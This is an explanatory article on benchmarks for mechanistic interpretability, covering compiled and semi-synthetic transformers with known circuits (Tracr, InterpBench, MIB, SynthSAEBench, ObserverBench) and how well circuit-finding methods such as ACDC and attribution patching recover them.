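Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk", since the task had been to find the program. He took the result as evidence that trained networks often interpolate between examples instead of learning a program, and argued that researchers should expect only limited progress from trying to reverse-engineer larger networks completely. One small transformer trained on a deliberately awkward function is weak evidence for such broad conclusions, particularly as Bakalova's method later found simple programs in other trained transformers. But the result does show that a network can be accurate on nearly every input without containing the program that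 produced its labels. Casper also noted that the explanation didn't account for why the network's mistakes clustered along the curved boundaries.

### Two explanations of one transformer

Later in 2023, another researcher came to a different view of the same transformer. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* treats each value of $x$ as a row of the grid. Every row follows one of six patterns, such as all 0s, or 0s followed by 1s. In this account, the network builds the patterns from a few simple operations, such as pushing the right-hand part of a row towards 0. With the residual stream and all but four of the MLP layer's 1,024 neurons set to zero, the network still matched 98.7% of its original answers.

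The researcher had chosen those four neurons deliberately, so the high match is weaker evidence than it would be for neurons predicted in advance. The evidence about attention is more convincing. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected variation in attention to be little more than noise. In the new analysis, leaving one attention head free and fixing the rest raised agreement with the full network from 92.9% to 97.1%, and leaving two free raised it to 98.9%. These heads seem to carry information about $y$, which the network needs to decide where a row changes label.

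The two accounts may be partly compatible. In a later comment, the second researcher suggested that the network might have learned the row patterns as an algorithm while only interpolating the points where they change. Casper found both analyses impressive and was struck by how differently they described the same process. The second researcher noted that "There's no solution manual for MI" (mechanistic interpretability). Casper could check an answer about the labelling program because he had written it, but gradient descent had produced the network's mechanism, so nobody could check the explanations of it in the same way.

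Each puzzle in Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a series still running in 2026, provides a small trained network and states its task, such as counting the distinct symbols in a list of ten. The solver only has to work out how the network does it.

A compiler can produce a model whose mechanism is known in advance. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses Tracr to compile two RASP programs that both detect an "a" followed immediately by a "b". One applies a single rule to the pair. The other checks separately whether the previous letter is "a" and whether the current letter is "b", then combines the results. The researchers ran both models on all 30 strings of one to four letters made from "a" and "b". The outputs agreed at all 98 positions, so behaviour on these strings cannot distinguish the models. A tool that explains mechanisms should give a different explanation for each.

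## Making known circuits look more like trained ones

The maker of a compiled transformer knows exactly how it works, but the network differs from a language model in several ways. Most of its weights and activations are zero, each variable has its own direction in the residual stream, no features are in superposition, and the whole network performs a single task. These differences limit what a tool's score on a compiled model can show.

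Since 2023, researchers have tried to make these networks more like trained ones while still knowing how they work. Gradient descent produces ordinary weights, but it can also produce an algorithm that nobody planned. Each attempt therefore adds constraints meant to keep the network using the known algorithm.

### Compressing a compiled model

Lindner and colleagues made the first attempt in the paper that introduced Tracr. They forced a compiled model to work with a smaller residual stream, so that its variables would have to share space. A single matrix $W$ converts between the original $D$ dimensions and a smaller number $d$. Whenever a layer writes to the residual stream, $W$ compresses the result into $d$ dimensions, and whenever a layer reads from it, the transpose of $W$ expands it back to $D$. Lindner and colleagues used the same $W$ at every layer, trained only $W$ and left all the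 other weights as compiled. The training minimised the average over inputs $x$ of

$$\text{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_{i}\big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2,$$

where $f$ is the compiled model, $\hat f_W$ is the compressed one, and $h_i$ and $\hat h_{W,i}$ are their outputs at layer $i$. The first term penalises wrong final answers. The second penalises intermediate results that differ from the compiled model's.

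For `frac_prevs`, the program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", 6 dimensions worked essentially as well as the original 14, but performance fell below 6. The researchers knew what each original dimension meant, so they could see what the compression had done with it. With 8 dimensions, the variables that the program needs mostly kept their own dimensions. The dimensions for the letters a, b and c disappeared, since the program does not need to distinguish between these letters. The token positions shared directions, which is called superposition. This does little harm because no two positions occur together. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions with the most variation, did not single out the variables that the program needs.

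For the sorting program, the compressed model matched the compiled one less closely. It sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between the two models' layer outputs stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each number's place in the sorted list. The compiled model has a separate dimension for each possible place, while the compressed model seems to store the place as a single number.

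This is a problem if the compressed model is used as a test. Suppose a tool correctly reports that the model stores the place as one number. The compiler's notes describe a separate dimension for each place, so a researcher who relied on them would mark the tool wrong. The encoding changed even though Lindner and colleagues had tightly constrained gradient descent. It could change only one matrix, and the second loss term penalised any departure from the compiled model. Loosening these constraints, for example by using a different matrix at each layer, might produce more realistic models but would weaken the guarantee further. The change did not show up in the model's accuracy, and the researchers discovered it only by comparing the two models layer by layer.

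Compression also leaves much of a compiled model's oddity in place. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that it doesn't change the model's structure, and that components that are entirely zero stay zero.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead trained transformers from scratch, using the compiled models as teachers. They call the results semi-synthetic transformers because gradient descent sets the weights, but the model has to implement a known circuit. Their method extends interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2022.

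An interchange intervention runs a network on one input, the base, but replaces one of its internal values with the value the network computes on another input, the source. Suppose a program adds $a$, $b$ and $c$ by first computing $u = a + b$ and then $u + c$. On the base (2, 3, 4), it returns 9. Taking $u$ from the source (5, 1, 7) changes $u$ from 5 to 6, so the program now returns 10. If an attention head in a transformer is supposed to compute $u$, swapping that head's output in the same way should also make the transformer answer 10.

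Interchange intervention training turns this check into a training goal. Let $I(M, b, s, V)$ be the output of model $M$ on base $b$ when the value of $V$ comes from source $s$. If $H$ is the compiled model, $T$ is the transformer in training and $\Pi(V)$ is the part of $T$ assigned to variable $V$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{interchange}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{loss}\Big(I(H, b, s, V),\; I\big(T, b, s, \Pi(V)\big)\Big).$$

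The weakness is that training never swaps the parts of the transformer that have no assigned variable. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute $3x + 2$ and has three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. The circuit's node could compute $A = 3x + 2$ while the two spare nodes, $B$ and $C$, each compute $x$, and the output could be $A + B - C$. The spare nodes cancel out, so the output is correct for every $x$. With base input 1 and source input 4, swapping $A$ gives $14 + 1 - 1 = 14$, as it should. But swapping only $B$ gives $5 + 4 - 1 = 8$ instead of 5, so the output depends on $B$ even though $B$ has no effect according to the answer key.

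Strict interchange intervention training closes this gap with a second loss. It picks a spare component $N$, swaps its value and penalises the transformer if the output moves away from the base's correct answer $y_b$:

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{loss}\big(y_b,\; I(T, b, s, N)\big).$$

In the example, the squared error would be $(5 - 8)^2 = 9$, so training would push the network to stop using $B$. The strictness loss still allows a spare component to add the same amount to the output on every input, because swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. A third loss penalizes errors in the transformer's answers when nothing is swapped.

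Gupta and colleagues released 86 models trained in this way as a benchmark, InterpBench. Of these, 85 follow RASP programs, 26 written by GPT-4 and 59 taken from Thurnherr and Scheurer's TracrBench. The last model follows a simplified version of the circuit found in GPT-2 Small for sentences such as the one about John and Mary. One part detects the repeated name, another passes this on, and a third raises the logits of all the other names. The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, where Tracr usually needs one or two, so a tool has some spare heads to rule out.

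The researchers evaluated 16 of the program-based models in detail, after training them until every swap in the validation data gave the right result. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card. The tasks are easier than the collection's size suggests. In eight of the 16 models, the published measurements are identical for everything in the circuit, which suggests the circuit has only one component. One of these tasks is to say whether each word has an odd or even number of letters. Each word is a single token, so one MLP layer can look up the answer.

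### Checking the circuits and their realism

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the models follow their circuits by swapping one component at a time and counting how often the output changed. In most of the 16 models, swapping a component outside the circuit almost never changed the output, and no such component changed it more than 9% of the time. Without the strictness loss, some of these components had large effects, so the original training method had not produced the intended circuits.

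They ran the same check on the circuit in GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had used as ground truth. Swapping a component inside the circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it. Some outside components mattered more than some inside ones. These averages exclude the first MLP layer, which is also outside the reference circuit. Swapping that layer changed the output 99.9% of the time, yet a circuit-finding method that included it would score lower for doing so.

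To test realism, Gupta and colleagues compared their models with transformers trained normally on the same tasks. For the task `frac_prevs`, they measured the distance between the models' weight distributions, where 0 means identical. They also used ACDC, which tests and removes connections one at a time, to prune each model at a range of thresholds. They then checked whether accuracy, averaged over five tasks, fell in a similar pattern.

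| Model | Distance from ordinary weights | Correlation with ordinary model's accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Strict interchange training | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Interchange training without the strictness loss | 0.12 | 0.86 |

On both measures, the semi-synthetic models are much closer to ordinary models than compiled ones are. The strictness loss may make the semi-synthetic models slightly less realistic, though Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a firm claim. ACDC was also generally worse at identifying circuits in these models than in the compiled ones.

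The weight comparison is weaker evidence than the pruning comparison, because shuffling all the weights in a matrix would destroy whatever it computes without changing their distribution. The pruning comparison depends on how the components work together. In both comparisons, though, the "ordinary" model is a tiny transformer trained on one toy task, so the results don't show that the models with known circuits resemble a language model, which has to do thousands of things with the same weights.

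### A clearer ranking of circuit finders

Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested ACDC and subnetwork probing, which learns a mask for each component, on two compiled programs and a few circuits found by hand. The results did not clearly show which method was better. Gupta and colleagues had 16 models, so they could compare methods statistically. They also tested edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from a gradient, and a variant of each of the last two methods. The variant of subnetwork probing learns a mask for each connection. The variant of attribution patching uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input.

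Each method's score is its AUC for identifying connections. The middle column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means that neither method tends to score higher.

| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, by component | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
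| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork probing, by connection | 0.541 | 0.028 |

ACDC clearly beat edge attribution patching and the original form of subnetwork probing. The other two results are harder to interpret because the smaller difference is the statistically significant one. Gupta and colleagues name a test that treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, but with 16 scores per method, such a test could not give a p-value of 0.028 for a chance of 0.541. The p-values probably come from comparing the methods model by model, which can detect a small but consistent advantage. The first two results would remain significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons, but the one with a p-value of 0.028 would not.

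Gupta and colleagues conclude that attribution patching with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC on these tasks. But 16 models may be too few to detect a modest difference, so "not clearly worse" would be a safer conclusion. The result is still useful because the gradient method is much faster.

### Small gradients and zero ablation

Edge attribution patching came last here, although in Syed and colleagues' tests it had beaten ACDC on two of three circuits found by hand. When Gupta and colleagues looked into this, they found that their models had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained them until they made no errors. This could handicap the method. Suppose a component's value $a$ is −10 on the corrupted input and 10 on the clean one, and the output is $1/(1 + e^{-a})$. The output rises from almost 0 to almost 1, but at $a = 10$ the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of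 about 0.000045. Edge attribution patching would estimate the effect as

$$20 \times 0.000045 \approx 0.0009,$$

about a thousandth of the true value. The average slope between −10 and 10 is 0.05, and $20 \times 0.05 = 1$, so integrated gradients get the right answer. This fits the results, since the version with integrated gradients did well on the same models. It can't be the whole explanation, however. The score depends only on how a method ranks the connections, and shrinking every estimate by the same factor wouldn't change the ranking. The gradients must also be misleading about which connections matter more.

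The circuits look less clean under zero ablation. In eight of the 16 models, setting a spare component to zero changed at least some outputs. The effect was largest in a model that computes the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones, where zeroing the median spare component changed 75% of outputs. In a model that detects spam keywords, zeroing the circuit's own component changed nothing, while zeroing one of the spare ones changed 10% of outputs, so a tool that relied on zero ablation would pick the spare component and miss the real one. On Tracr's own models, by contrast, ACDC's perfect scores came from using zero ablation.

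The constants that the strictness loss permits can explain some of this, because replacing a constant with zero changes the output. But they can't explain the errors that appeared when Gupta and colleagues replaced all the spare components at once with their average values, which would be harmless if each component were constant. For `frac_prevs`, this reduced accuracy to zero, where an answer counted as right if it was within 0.05. More than half of the answers were off by between 0.1 and 0.25, a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. Among the 14 models that sort tokens into categories, accuracy after this change ranged from 63% to 100%.

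Replacing any single spare component of the `frac_prevs` model with its average had changed at most 9% of outputs. The spare components therefore probably do vary with the input, and either their small effects add up or they compensate for one another when only one is replaced. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true". They also note that replacing many components at once can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, so even a perfect circuit would be expected to lose some accuracy. For the 69 models they added later, they changed the training so that each spare component had a 50% chance of being swapped at every step and all those chosen were swapped together, which discourages the components from compensating for one another.

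These problems matter for a further claim by Gupta and colleagues, who call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis" and argue that a method that can't find accurate circuits here won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. "Best case" would be a better name, since the argument depends on these models being easy. It also works only if large models share whatever makes a method fail on InterpBench, and they may not have the flat gradients of a network trained to perfection. Edge attribution patching failed on InterpBench, yet in a later benchmark it picked out circuits that reproduce the behaviour of much larger models quite well. Gupta and colleagues themselves left out sparse autoencoders because the InterpBench models have too few features for a fair test.

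### Several circuits in one network

Training several circuits into the same transformer can make the models more realistic. A follow-up project in 2024 did this with four simple tasks, including checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters. An extra token at the start of each input identifies the task. Different tasks use different attention heads but share MLP layers, which is meant to make individual neurons serve several unrelated purposes, as they do in language models.

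Mixing tasks complicated the interchange interventions, because a swap between two inputs might make the network check brackets in a string of letters, for which the bracket program has no defined output. The researchers therefore replaced each invalid token with a random valid one. Carelessly chosen examples could cause problems even with a single task. Almost all random strings of brackets are unbalanced, so a transformer could get about 99% right by always answering "no", without learning the intended circuit. The researchers had to construct a more even mix of balanced and unbalanced strings.

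The project ended before anyone had tried sparse autoencoders on the models or checked whether the neurons served several purposes. The researchers also saw that if an autoencoder didn't find the expected features, the result would be hard to interpret, because the autoencoder might be at fault or the training might not have put those features there.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the network. They generate artificial activations from a large set of known features, so they know exactly which features are active in each one. The features overlap in superposition, some tend to occur together, and some are special cases of others. Autoencoders trained on this data show several problems also seen with language models. For example, an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations well without having learned good features.

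One type, the matching pursuit autoencoder, takes this further. It chooses the active features more flexibly, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it uses the noise from superposition to improve its reconstructions without learning the true features. On a real language model, whose true features are unknown, researchers could easily have mistaken the better reconstruction for progress. However, the benchmark's artificial activations aren't part of any computation, so it can't test whether a tool can correctly explain what a network does with its features.

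### Known circuits and language models side by side

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included one semi-synthetic model in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, alongside four ordinary language models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the semi-synthetic model themselves for the John-and-Mary task, using InterpBench's method rather than one of its released models. Training took 70 hours on a much more powerful graphics card.

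The ordinary models have no known circuit, so Mueller and colleagues scored methods on how well the circuits they found reproduced the model's behaviour. Let $m$ be the difference between the logits of two possible answers, $N$ the full model, and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

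which is 1 if the circuit gives the same logit difference as the full model. To avoid judging a method by a single circuit, they measured faithfulness at many sizes. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections, the behavioural error is

$$\int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk.$$

For the semi-synthetic model, the researchers could compute the AUC for identifying the true connections. The table shows both kinds of score on the John-and-Mary task.

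| Method | AUC on known circuit (higher is better) | Error on GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Error on Qwen 2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Swapping each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching, other input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Edge attribution patching, average value | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Edge attribution patching, learned value | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
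| Integrated gradients, varying the input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching by neuron | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Learned masks | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Integrated gradients on the activations did best on the known circuit and very well on both language models. The other methods often ranked differently on the known circuit than on the language models. Across all ten methods, the rank correlation between scores on the known circuit and scores on GPT-2 Small was about zero, though for Qwen it was about 0.65.

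Swapping each connection in turn shows the sharpest contrast, with the lowest error on GPT-2 Small but a worse result than random scores on the known circuit. It measures effects exactly, while attribution patching only estimates them. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have given it too few examples because it is so slow. They also note that the effect of removing several connections together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Neither point fully explains a score below random, since edge attribution patching also considers one connection at a time and scored 0.73.

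The three versions of edge attribution patching differ only in what replaces a connection's value: its value on another input, its average, or a fixed value learned to do as little harm as possible. The first version has a far better behavioural score than the other two on GPT-2 Small, but it does slightly worse on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues expected it to do well on the behavioural score, which also replaces values with those from another input. Part of its large lead may therefore come from searching under the same conditions as the test. Without a known circuit for comparison, it would be hard to tell this advantage from a better ability to find the mechanism.

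One small model isn't enough to determine which score is right. It follows a single simplified circuit, and if its spare components have hidden effects like those in the InterpBench models, its answer key is imperfect too. The results for edge attribution patching also differ from those on InterpBench, where that method came last.

In a second track, Mueller and colleagues tested methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's ordinary dimensions, while a method trained with knowledge of the variable did best. This track uses ordinary language models, so the variables come from a guess about how the models solve each task. For two-digit addition, the guess is that a model stores whether to carry the one. All methods did poorly at finding this variable, and were at chance level on Gemma 2 2B. Mueller and colleagues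 point out that the variable may not exist in these models or may take a form the methods can't represent, which researchers could have checked in a semi-synthetic model.

Other researchers then competed on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components whose contribution varied between runs of examples. For finding variables, methods that could represent curved patterns in the activations made substantial gains.

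### Newer uses of known circuits

By 2026, some researchers wanted to use known circuits to train interpretability tools as well as test them. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* aims to train a circuit finder that works on models and tasks it hasn't seen. InterpBench has too few different examples for this, so the researchers added eight retrained TracrBench models. Seven went into a pool of 25 cases for training and validation, and the eighth went into a held-out set of 16. The researchers know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, so semi-synthetic models remain the closest substitute.

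Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, tests whether a tool's estimates lead to good decisions. One experiment uses 12 small transformers, each trained separately to compute a known function of two yes-or-no features,

$$y = 0.35x_1 + 0.25x_2 + \gamma x_1x_2,$$

plus some noise. The last term matters only when both features are present. An estimator reads the activations after the first block, and a controller uses its estimate to edit them repeatedly until the output reaches a target. When $\gamma$ was 1.15, an estimator that included the product $x_1x_2$ reduced the control error by 29% compared with one that treated the features separately. When $\gamma$ was 0, it had no reliable advantage.

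Here the researcher knows the function but not the circuit that computes it, so the ground truth is less complete than in InterpBench. The benchmark's other experiments use ordinary language models whose mechanisms are unknown. In GPT-2 Small, estimators that more accurately predicted the effects of removing components did not reliably choose better components to remove. Training an estimator directly on the loss from each choice reduced that loss by 18.5%.
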